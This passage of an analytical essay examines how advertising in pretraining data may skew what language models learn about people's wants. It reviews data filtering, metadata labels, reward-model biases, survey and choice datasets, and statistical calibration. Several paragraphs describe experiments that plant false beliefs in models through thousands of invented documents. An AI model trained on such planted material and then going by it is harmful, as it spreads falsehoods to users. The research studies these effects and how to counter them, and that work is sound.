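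Even if it does, a "reliable" source would be one that helps the model predict other text, as it was in this experiment. An advertisement full of adventurous drivers helps to predict other car advertisements, as well as reviews that repeat its slogan. If enough of the text about cars agrees with the advertisements, training could teach a model to trust them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can also seem consistent because so many people repeat them.

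Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether a claim's source affects how much a model learns from more natural text, and found little effect. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Different versions of the documents credited the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular. The choice of source made no difference to how far the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but the change also made many documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

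The two results are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model a perfect record of which source to trust, while the documents in the cake experiment all agreed, so the model never had to choose between sources. Text about car buyers falls between these cases, since reviews and advertisements partly disagree and many advertisements are easy to recognise.

Slocum and colleagues also found that documents worked best when they supported the claim directly and were consistent with one another, while realism mattered much less. Advertising is often both direct and consistent. A campaign repeats one message in many forms, and competing brands may all appeal to the same desire. False beliefs usually began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which is very few by pretraining standards. But this was concentrated extra training on a single fact, and the same number of advertisements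 scattered through a huge corpus would probably have less effect.

An explicit warning in the text may not help much either. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents that began and ended with strongly worded notices saying that the contents were untrue. When asked about the claims, the model identified them as fictional only about 9% of the time, compared with an average of 15% across the same four sets of documents when the notices were left out. Penman observes that models have no trouble with such notices when the document is in the prompt. A separate module that altered the training updates raised the figure to about 91%, which suggests that the model could represent the claims as fictional but ordinary training didn't lead it to do so.

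Most advertisements signal their purpose much less clearly than those notices do. In a similarly short training run, a price or a "buy now" button is unlikely to do more to make a model discount the text than a statement that everything in the document is false. But pretraining gives a model far more text from which to learn what such signs mean, and Penman's results don't cover pretraining.

The way a text presents its content can still affect how much a model absorbs. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training three open models on the same sentences in different settings. The sentences shifted a model's answers on a questionnaire about beliefs by 6 to 8 points less when they appeared as entries in a record of its thoughts than when they appeared as its replies in a conversation.

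The wording of training text also matters. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and colleagues (2026) trained models on text about animal welfare and found that evaluative or moralising wording shifted the models' later reasoning more than concrete descriptions of the same situations did. If this holds for other subjects, a health leaflet that tells people to cut down on sugar may influence a model more, per word, than a soft-drink advertisement that shows friends on a beach. That would fit the earlier finding that GPT-4's picture of an ideal person resembles health advice more than advertising. An advertisement that states its values outright, such as in a slogan about never settling for less, might have an effect closer to the leaflet's.

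## Filtering, reweighting and labelling the training data

Ordinary training may not teach a model to discount advertisements, so a developer might change the training data. The developer could remove marketing text, sample it less often, or keep it and label it. Researchers have tried all three methods, but mostly to raise scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their results show in detail how each method changes a corpus, but very little about how it affects what a model learns about human preferences.

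### What quality filters remove

Wettig and colleagues applied two well-known quality filters to their labelled web corpus. FineWeb-Edu is a small classifier that predicts how educational a large model would rate a page. DCLM-fasttext is a simpler classifier that scores pages by their resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. With each filter, they kept the highest-scoring 30 billion of about 200 billion tokens.

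| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisational news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisation's "about" page | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| **Marketing and publicity** | **18.8%** | **8.6%** | **5.1%** |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
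| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |

Neither filter targets marketing, but FineWeb-Edu cuts marketing's share of the text by more than half and DCLM-fasttext cuts it by nearly three-quarters. In the car example, 20% of buyers actually want adventure. A learner that took all the text at face value would estimate 29% from the unfiltered corpus, 24% after FineWeb-Edu and 23% after DCLM-fasttext.

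This calculation assumes that the remaining marketing is as slanted as the marketing the filters removed, and that all the other text is candid. But the remaining marketing may be harder to recognise. FineWeb-Edu removes most spam but only slightly reduces the share of organisational news, probably because press releases often explain something and so look educational.

The filters also remove first-hand accounts of what people ordinarily want. FineWeb-Edu cuts user reviews by about nine-tenths, more than it cuts product pages. The corpus originally had six times as much text from product pages as from reviews, and after FineWeb-Edu it has about twenty times as much. DCLM-fasttext lowers the ratio to a little over two to one and raises the shares of comment sections and personal blogs, where people also discuss what they bought. So two filters with similar effects on marketing could have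 opposite effects on what a model learns from customers.

FineWeb-Edu also changes the mix of topics. Health rises from 6.5% of the text to 14.3% and religion from 4.8% to 8.1%, while travel falls from 3.3% to 1.3% and fashion and beauty from 2.4% to 0.3%. Much writing about health tells people how they ought to live, and GPT-4's description of an ideal person already resembled health advice. An educational filter might therefore reduce the influence of commercial ideals and increase that of moral or medical ones, though Wettig and colleagues did not test for this.

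The experiments measured the accuracy of models with about a billion parameters on nine sets of questions. Average accuracy rose from 51.6% without a quality filter to 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1% with DCLM-fasttext. But on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, FineWeb-Edu lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 56.0%.

Both filters also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, rose from 12.1 to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu and to 14.0 with DCLM-fasttext. Some of this is harmless, since a model trained on fewer product pages will predict them less well. But the models may also have become worse at predicting how ordinary people write about their lives, and a single perplexity figure doesn't show how much of the increase comes from each.

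### Selecting by commercial bias

A developer who wanted to remove marketing but keep reviews could use the commercial-bias labels from Idahl and colleagues. The labels depend on whether a text mentions drawbacks and alternatives, whether its main purpose is to inform or to sell, and how openly it pushes the reader to buy. The developer could keep documents with no bias or minimal bias, drop those with heavy bias and pure marketing, and decide separately about the useful company blogs in between. This would keep a balanced customer review and remove a sales article written to look like advice, even if both were on the same website.

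The scheme labels writing quality and educational value separately, so the developer wouldn't have to reject a review because it is casually written or teaches nothing. With a single quality score, the developer couldn't separate these qualities, and a polished brochure may well score higher than an honest complaint full of typos.

The labelling takes fairly little compute. The largest of the three models takes about ten hours to label a million documents on one modern graphics processor. In one run, Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours with 3,936 older processors. They have not yet tested whether filtering with the labels produces better models, which they call the ultimate measure of the labels' usefulness.

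The label also covers only commercial influence. A blog post that presents an enviable family life without selling anything would probably get the lowest commercial-bias rating, as would a public campaign against drinking. Filtering by this label would therefore remove little unpaid self-presentation or moral persuasion.

### Changing the mixture

Reweighting changes how often each kind of text appears in training, but need not remove any kind completely. To choose the weights, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models, each on a different random mixture of formats, and fitted a statistical model to predict test performance from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. They repeated the process for topics.

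The mixture of formats tuned to two tests, HellaSwag and MMLU (exam-style knowledge questions), raised tutorials from 3.6% of the text to 20.3% and academic writing from 2.7% to 16.9%. It cut marketing and publicity to 6.8% and user reviews to 0.0% (rounded). Combined with the mixture of topics, it raised average accuracy on the nine tests from 51.6% to 54.6%.

Reviews dropped out of the mixture because they didn't improve results on those two tests, neither of which measures what customers want. Developers could use the same search to find the mixture that trains models to predict people's choices best, if they had a good test of that. Training the 512 models took only about 360 hours of processor time, so the lack of such a test is a bigger obstacle than the computing time.

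Myntti and colleagues studied the effect of each register by training separate models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens. They scored each model by its average accuracy on nine tests, most of which Wettig and colleagues also used.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Informational persuasion | 0.393 |
| News | 0.418 |
| Discussion forums | 0.431 |
| Opinion | 0.447 |
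| Instructions | 0.447 |
| Unsorted web text | 0.457 |
| Instructions and descriptions, mixed | 0.466 |
| The same mixture with opinion added | 0.475 |

Of the nine main registers, only song lyrics and machine-translated text produced weaker models than persuasion. Opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, did surprisingly well. Adding it to the mixture greatly improved scores on a test of common sense. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model for each kind of text, so small gaps between models may be due to chance, but the gap between persuasion and opinion is fairly large.

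These tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show how much a model learns about people's preferences from advertisements or opinions. A model trained only on advertisements may fail at school science and still have learned a great deal about what people will pay for. Reviewers tend to have extreme views, so a model trained on opinions may overestimate how strongly most people feel, even if it is good at common-sense questions.

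The test of reasoning about social situations is the closest of the nine to the subject of what people want. No model's accuracy on it rose by more than about 0.03 during training, so it would be poor at detecting differences between registers. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tests puts some registers at a disadvantage, most obviously song lyrics. None of their mixtures contained the persuasion register, so the results don't show how a modest amount of marketing would affect a good mixture.

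Neither filtering nor reweighting can restore wants that hardly anyone writes about, such as a heater that works.

### Why a label can help

A language model's answer already depends on what kind of text a question resembles. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, had the base version of Tulu 3, an open model, complete two sentences. It completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20. The model had learned both associations, and the wording affected which one it produced.

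If $q$ is the question, $w$ a possible want and $s$ a kind of source, the model's answer is roughly an average over sources:

$$P(w \mid q) = \sum_s P(w \mid q, s)\, P(s \mid q)$$

Suppose a model has learned that adventure appears in 70% of car advertisements and 20% of reviews. If it gives a question about car buyers a 60% chance of being the start of an advertisement and a 40% chance of being the start of a review, it gives adventure a probability of 50%. If every training document carried a label for its source, the developer could add the "review" label to the question. The chance of a review would then be 100%, and the probability of adventure would be 20%.

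The advertisements can stay in the training data, so the model can still learn what cars cost, which features exist and how advertisers write. The model also gets a direct signal of who is speaking, which it would otherwise have to infer from the text.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) showed that labels can work this way for offensive language. In its method, called conditional training, an automatic scorer rates every sentence, and a marker before the sentence marks the score as good or bad. The model trains on all the sentences, and the developer puts the "good" marker in front of its output when people use it. The text it generated had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary training.

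Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with filtering and other methods, and also tested it on private information and badly formatted computer code. In all three cases, conditional training gave one of the best trade-offs between clean output and general ability. Filtering produced cleaner output only for the code. They argue against removing all undesirable text because earlier work found that this damages a model's abilities, and less varied training data can make a model less robust. Their models had only 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

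Marketing is harder to label than insults. A scorer can often recognise an insult from one sentence, but advertisers can mislead by choosing which facts to mention, even when every sentence is true. A label for marketing therefore has to describe where a text came from and why someone wrote it.

### Source labels in pretraining

Web addresses are the simplest source labels, because crawlers already record them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average test performance of an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

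Adding a domain name before a question at the time of use changed the model's behaviour. It answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with the name of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Names made up by Gao and colleagues also worked. The method still helped when they replaced the names with meaningless codes, which suggests that it mainly works by grouping documents from the same source. A model can then learn what each source is like from the documents themselves.

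A domain name is a crude label for value learning because one site can contain very different kinds of text. A large shop's website has seller descriptions and customer complaints, and a newspaper's site may carry sponsored articles alongside its reporting. Labels for format or commercial bias would separate these better. Gao and colleagues found that their method also works with topics assigned by a language model, so there is no obvious technical barrier to using such labels. However, they did not try labels for commercial purpose.

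Labels can also make a model less accurate when it is used without them. When Gao and colleagues kept the domain names throughout training and then left them out when using the model, it answered 28.8% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model. The final stage of unlabelled training is meant to prevent this, but it could bring back part of the original problem. Unlabelled text contains advertisements and reviews in their usual proportions, so the model may return to the average of the two when a question has no label.

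*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a related weakness in experiments with artificial languages. Training with labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not short ones, because the models became worse at inferring the hidden context from a small amount of text. "What do people want from a car?" is a short prompt with almost no context, so labelled training might help least with this sort of question unless the developer supplies a label.

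This may also explain why the notices in Penman's experiment failed, since the later questions didn't include them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did find a small effect even when the question had no label. Still, it seems safest to assume that a label has to be present when the model is used as well as in training.

Someone then has to choose the label. The label "customer review" would give the wants that reviewers mention, so it would include their extreme opinions and leave out heaters, which they don't mention. No label corresponds to people in general, because everyone writes in some particular role. A developer could invent a domain name that suggests an honest survey of car buyers, as Gao and colleagues invented one for trivia. But if the training data contained few such surveys, the model would mostly learn to imitate their style. Labelling makes the choice of which source to trust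 explicit but doesn't remove it, and that choice is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann think a learner needs.

### Correcting the reward model

Changing the pretraining data does not change the later ratings, and reward models have biases of their own. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features that might raise a reward model's score for an answer without making the answer better: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Several of these are also common in promotional writing.

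For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions to make the feature much stronger. They then had it rewrite the results without the feature, so that both versions were model rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority judgement.

On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's preferences (−0.12) and positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness.

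The training data seems to be part of the cause. When only one of two answers used a list, the human raters in that data chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can turn a mild tendency, like the one toward jargon, into a strong one.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to prefer the one raters had chosen. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

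| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The two increases came from overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so there was no excess to remove. The method also adds the feature only to the losing answer, which teaches the models to penalise the feature when they should often ignore it. Anyone using this approach needs human judgments for each feature to find out whether the models are biased and in which direction.

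Developers could build similar pairs of answers about what people want. One answer might describe car buyers the way a good survey would, and the other the way an advertisement would. Both would have the same length and tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied only the style of answers, so it is unknown whether this would work.

Some preferences appear in post-training without any examples that a developer could correct. Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend one and pick one. In 26 categories, the most common pick differed from the brand the models named most often. For example, they most often named Nike but picked Brooks, and Google but picked DuckDuckGo. The brands they named were market leaders, while most of the picks were smaller brands with a specialist following.

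To find out when this taste develops, Parikh examined three open models at each stage of training. The largest change came with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It raised the probability of choosing the specialist brand over the market leader by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet Parikh searched 260,000 such pairs for one of the models and found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that recommended one of these brands. Choices unrelated to brands also changed. When asked to choose a sauce, the same model gave pesto a probability of 5% before post-training and 67% after direct preference optimisation.

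Parikh suspects that the models' brand preferences come from the AI systems that judge which answers are better. In the one case where GPT-4o was the only judge, training moved the model's choices 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends (plausible range 2 to 14). All three models come from the same laboratory, and in one of them the change appeared at a later stage when the choices were measured differently.

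A model can sensibly suggest pesto even if it correctly predicts that most people buy ketchup, so this taste matters mainly where a company uses the model's choices as a substitute for its customers' choices. Filtering advertisements out of the pretraining data would not remove this taste, and the preference data contained almost no brand comparisons to filter out.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the share of marketing text in a model's training data and measured the effect on what the model learns about people's preferences. The closest is *Assert, don't describe*, which varied the wording of text about animal welfare. Brazilek and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages that differed in one feature, such as certainty or moral vocabulary, and trained separate copies of a model on the 100 passages in each version. They then compared the probabilities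 each copy gave to two prepared answers with nearly the same vocabulary, so that familiar words alone could not decide the result.

Confident wording shifted the smaller of the two models tested by 0.192 on the study's scale, but the larger one by only 0.013, which could be chance. An experiment on marketing should therefore include models of more than one size.

An experiment could use the corpus that Wettig and colleagues have already labelled. Researchers would train matched models on text with, say, 0%, 5%, 20%, 40% and 60% marketing and publicity. The total amount of text and the mixture of topics should stay the same, because otherwise the model trained on the least marketing would also be trained on the least text about cars. Half of the models would be trained with a label for the source of every document, and half without.

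The researchers could then give each model sentences such as "The main reason she chose that car was" and compare the probabilities the models assign to a fixed list of endings. They would need several wordings, since Parikh's browser example shows how much the results depend on wording. They could check the results against purchase records for what buyers pay extra for, time-use diaries for how people spend their evenings, and surveys for the reasons people give. Each comparison would need its own score, because a model trained on less marketing might match survey answers better but purchase records worse.

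In the car example, the error was the share of marketing, $m$, times the gap between the share of advertisements that show a want, $d$, and the true share of people who have it, $t$. For a real model, the formula needs one more factor:

$$\text{error} = k\,m\,(d - t)$$

Here $k$ measures how far the model takes advertisements at face value. It is 1 for the naive learner and 0 for a model that discounts advertisements completely. With $d - t$ at 0.5, raising the share of marketing from 0% to 60% would increase the error by 30 percentage points if $k$ is 1, but by only 3 points if $k$ is 0.1. Nobody knows which value is closer to that of real models, and the main purpose of the experiment would be to estimate $k$.

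Subjects that hardly anyone advertises, such as sleep or friendship, would serve as a check. If errors about them rose as steeply with the share of marketing as errors about cars and cosmetics did, the cause would probably be the loss of other text, not the marketing. When the training text is labelled and the question carries a "review" label, the error should stay about the same at every share of marketing. If it also stayed the same without labels, models would already be separating the sources well enough, and developers could leave the advertisements in.

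The classifier would miss some disguised advertising, so even the 0% corpus would contain a little. A university group could manage the computing. Wettig and colleagues needed 183 processor-hours to train a model with about a billion parameters, so running each of the ten conditions three times would take about 5,500 processor-hours, and larger models would add to that.

The last stage would be to give all the models the same post-training and test them again. Christian and colleagues found that differences from pretraining can survive in reward models, while Parikh's results suggest that post-training can itself introduce preferences. If the models then gave the same answers regardless of the share of marketing in their pretraining data, developers would do better to examine who judges the answers than to clean that data.

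## Correcting with records of choices and survey answers

A developer has to add other evidence to capture wants that are missing from the training text. Answers from well-sampled surveys and records of choices are good candidates, because the people who produced them were mostly not trying to sell anything.

### Training on experimental choices

Psychology experiments supply the largest such records. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 experiments, and rewrote them as plain text in a dataset called Psych-101. A typical record describes a task, such as choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts, then lists what one participant chose and won on each turn. They used the dataset to train Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They scored the model only on the words that recorded a choice, so it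 learned to predict people's decisions and not the instructions around them.

The researchers set aside a tenth of the participants for testing, and also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table converts their scores into the probability each model gave to the choice a person then made (averaged on a logarithmic scale).

| Test | Llama before the extra training | Centaur | Specialised psychological model |
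|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 56% | 64% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 53% | 60% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 54% | 66% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 15% | 19% | – |

The third test is less novel than it seems, because Psych-101 also contains tasks with more than three options. Still, Centaur improved on Llama in every test, including one on a kind of reasoning that Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data.

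However, predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which one option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through. A program that always repeats the last choice will predict most of a person's choices correctly, because people mostly repeat themselves, but when it plays alone it keeps choosing the same option after the swap. Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. On another task, Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played like people, while Namazova and colleagues found clear differences, so the two teams disagree about how serious the problem is.

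A value learner could fail in the same way. If it uses last year's renewal to predict that someone will renew their gym membership, it may be right every year without learning whether they want to go to the gym.

Other critics suspected that models like Centaur ignore the content of a task and just continue the pattern of choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this by replacing task and outcome details with vague placeholders such as "some points". On average, the models' predictions became worse than chance, so they had been using the details. They also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur on familiar experiments. On 18 new experiments, though, only three of their 14 trained models beat a 14-billion-parameter model without the extra training. They conclude that the range of experiments in the training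 data limits these models more than model size does.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a larger collection, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,000 people. They found that the usual post-training made models slightly worse at predicting people, and that this effect had grown over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Centaur's training improved its predictions, even on tasks it had not seen, so post-training doesn't have to make models less accurate about people.

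Adding details such as a participant's age, nationality and education barely improved predictions of that person's choices. Past behaviour seems more useful. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) followed 591 people through several kinds of task and trained a model to predict each person's behaviour in one task from their behaviour in another. For choices that involved risk or delay, the model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 49% when it had seen only their behaviour in a different category of task. That was a small improvement on the 48% from an ordinary model of 14 billion parameters and the 45% from a Centaur-style model.

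These datasets contain little about what people want from life. Participants choose between gambles, sort shapes and play games for small rewards, so the data mainly show how people turn a goal into a choice. The data could still help a value learner, which needs a realistic model of human error to infer people's wants from their choices. They could correct the assumption that people are nearly always rational, but they wouldn't show how many car buyers want adventure.

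### Training on survey answers

Surveys cover a wider range of subjects. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP from American opinion polls. Its training set has 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center, with answers from 22 groups, such as Southerners or college graduates. They give the model a question and the name of a group, and train the model to match its probability for each answer to the share of the group who chose it. If 30% of Southerners chose "somewhat likely", the model should give that answer a probability of 30%.

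Suh and colleagues measured how far the predicted answers would have to move along the response scale to match the real ones. Training Llama 3 70B on SubPOP cut this distance from 0.138 to 0.094 on Pew questions about topics outside the training data, and from 0.160 to 0.096 on questions from a different survey organisation. Two samples of real people would differ by only about 0.03, so a good deal of error remained. A smaller model also improved for age groups, which did not appear in the training data. From the trend in their results, Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce the distance to about 0.07 for one of their models.

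Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had much less success with SubPOP on new questions. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, they trained models on SubPOP to simulate answers to three questions. The average answer was off by 33% for a question about the Supreme Court, 45% for one about living standards and 181% for one about people's daily calorie intake. The calorie question required a free description of meals instead of a choice from a list, so it was very different from anything in SubPOP. But the first two were ordinary Pew questions, which suggests that a model can do well on a large set of questions and still do badly on particular ones.

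Training on survey answers can also restore some of the variety that simulated populations lack. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), four models were trained on three large surveys. After roughly 3,000 examples, the diversity of their answers was within about 10% of that of real answers. One small model got worse when trained on very few examples, then improved with more.

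A model's answers can vary as much as people's do and still misrepresent how groups differ. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) checked whether models reproduce the differences between groups defined by country, age, sex, education and so on. They trained six models on answers from Mexico and, separately, from Germany, then asked about happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. The Mexican training moved the models closer to Mexico's average answers but made their answers for different groups within Mexico, which were already too similar, even more alike. The German training moved the models away from the German average. The models were also poor at reproducing which groups resemble each other, and neither training improved this.

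The problem may come partly from the method, which trains a model on one typical answer per country, whereas SubPOP uses the spread of answers within each group. A developer who wants to know what different people want should therefore train on the full spread, and test the model on groups as well as on the average.

### Learning how audiences respond to persuasion

A learner with a realistic model of audiences, in place of the naive listener in the earlier model of advice, could work out more from what advertisers choose to show. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, trained language models to change their beliefs the way people do, according to equations from psychology and economics. One of the equations modifies Bayes' rule:

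$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{guilty})^{\beta}\, P(\text{guilty})^{\alpha}$$

An ideal reasoner has $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1. Someone with a $\beta$ below 1 reacts too little to evidence, and someone with an $\alpha$ below 1 gives too little weight to their earlier beliefs.

The setting was a courtroom game based on trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A prosecutor revealed evidence in three rounds, and the model, acting as the court, stated how likely the defendant was to be guilty. In training, the model was rewarded for matching the equation's answer. When tested with values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and similar parameters outside the main training range, three small models had errors that were lower by an average of 26.5% after training. When Cheng and colleagues trained the models on the equation above and tested them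 on others, the models did worst on motivated updating, in which people resist evidence against a belief they would like to keep. This resistance is probably common among people who see advertisements for something they already enjoy.

The models learned from equations, not from records of people changing their minds, so they can be only as realistic as the equations. Cheng and colleagues made one comparison with real decisions, in which they estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the verdicts of each court session and gave larger models the equation in the prompt. The stronger models matched the real verdicts somewhat more often with the equation than with a description of the judge's character. No one has yet tried this with advertisements and purchases.

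### Calibrating a large biased source

A developer can also leave the model as it is and correct its estimates with a small random sample of people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this statistical calibration. Krsteski and colleagues write the corrected estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda\,\hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - \lambda\,\hat y_j\right)$$

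Here $\hat y$ is the model's prediction for a person and $y$ is that person's real answer. The first part averages the predictions for a large number $N$ of people. The second part measures how wrong the predictions are for the $n$ people who answered. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

Suppose a model that has read too many car advertisements predicts that 50% of 100,000 buyers want adventure. A researcher asks a random sample of 100 of them, and 22 say they do. The model had predicted 52% for those 100 people, which is 30 points too high. With $\lambda$ at 1, the corrected estimate is 50 − 30 = 20%. This is lower than the 22% from the sample alone because the model predicted 52% for the sample but 50% for all buyers, which suggests that the sample happened to include a slightly higher share of adventure-seekers.

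Krsteski and colleagues tested the method with 100 real answers per question. Their four ways of simulating people had average errors of 35% to 86% before correction and 3% to 5% after. The formula reduced the error largely by giving the models' predictions little weight, with the best values of $\lambda$ averaging between 0.05 and 0.3. The predictions added about as much precision as 1 to 14 extra respondents would have. Calibration therefore protects well against a biased model, but most of the information came from the hundred well-chosen people.

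It also corrects only the estimate. The model would answer the next question with the same bias, so each new question needs its own sample.

Applying the same correction to everyone can do harm if the bias differs between groups. In an invented example, half of all buyers live in cities and half in the countryside.

| | Truly want adventure | Model's prediction | After subtracting 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
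| City buyers | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Country buyers | 30% | 40% | 10% |
| All buyers | 20% | 50% | 20% |

The overall figure is now exactly right, but the estimate for country buyers has gone from 10 points too high to 20 points too low. Krsteski and colleagues saw something similar with the calorie question. Applying the same correction to everybody reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%.

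An unrepresentative sample makes the correction less accurate. If 80 of the 100 people questioned lived in cities, the model would appear to be 42 points too high on average, and the corrected figure for all buyers would be 8%. The sample alone would have given 14%, which is closer to the truth. Correcting each group separately would solve both problems, but it requires enough people in every group and some idea beforehand of which groups matter. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tests calibration on samples with too many conservatives, men or highly educated people. According to the paper, an unrepresentative sample causes little error if such groups respond to an experiment in similar ways.

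Any social desirability bias in the real answers also passes into the corrected estimate.

### When choices mislead

Choices can also mislead about what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

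They turn this into a model of someone scrolling through posts. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to each post, and with probability $p$ it moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise a reflective "system 2" decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value $\bar v$ from each post while it is still interested, and after each post it remains interested with probability $q$. Every post also costs $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. On these assumptions, if the person opens the app at all, the average session and its net value to system 2 are

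$$\text{posts} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The term with $p$ counts the posts the person scrolls through after losing interest. In the following invented cases, $\bar v$ is 1.5 and $W$ is 1.

| App | $p$ | $q$ | Posts per session | Value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
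| More interesting | 0.5 | 0.923 | 14 | 5.5 |

The two changed versions hold people's attention equally long, but one makes them worse off and the other better off. A company that wanted to please its users but judged by session length couldn't tell which it had built. If $p$ rose to 0.9, the average session would be worth −4, so system 2 would not open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit. In their model, system 2 alone decides whether to open the app, so how often people come back may be better evidence of what they want than how long they stay.

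*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) looked for this kind of conflict on Twitter, now called X. Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected the top ten posts in this ranking for each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

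The ranked posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and they left users feeling worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked for them, although in earlier experiments at Twitter the ranking had made people spend more time on the site. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the posts users said they valued, it contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have favoured posts that users already agreed with.

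People may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy an angry post, so some of the gap could come from the ratings. Even so, a system that learned only from engagement would have overestimated how much users wanted to see political anger. Milli and colleagues excluded paid posts from the study, so this kind of error can occur without advertising.

### Actual desires or endorsed ideals

Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, but philosophers disagree about which desires count.

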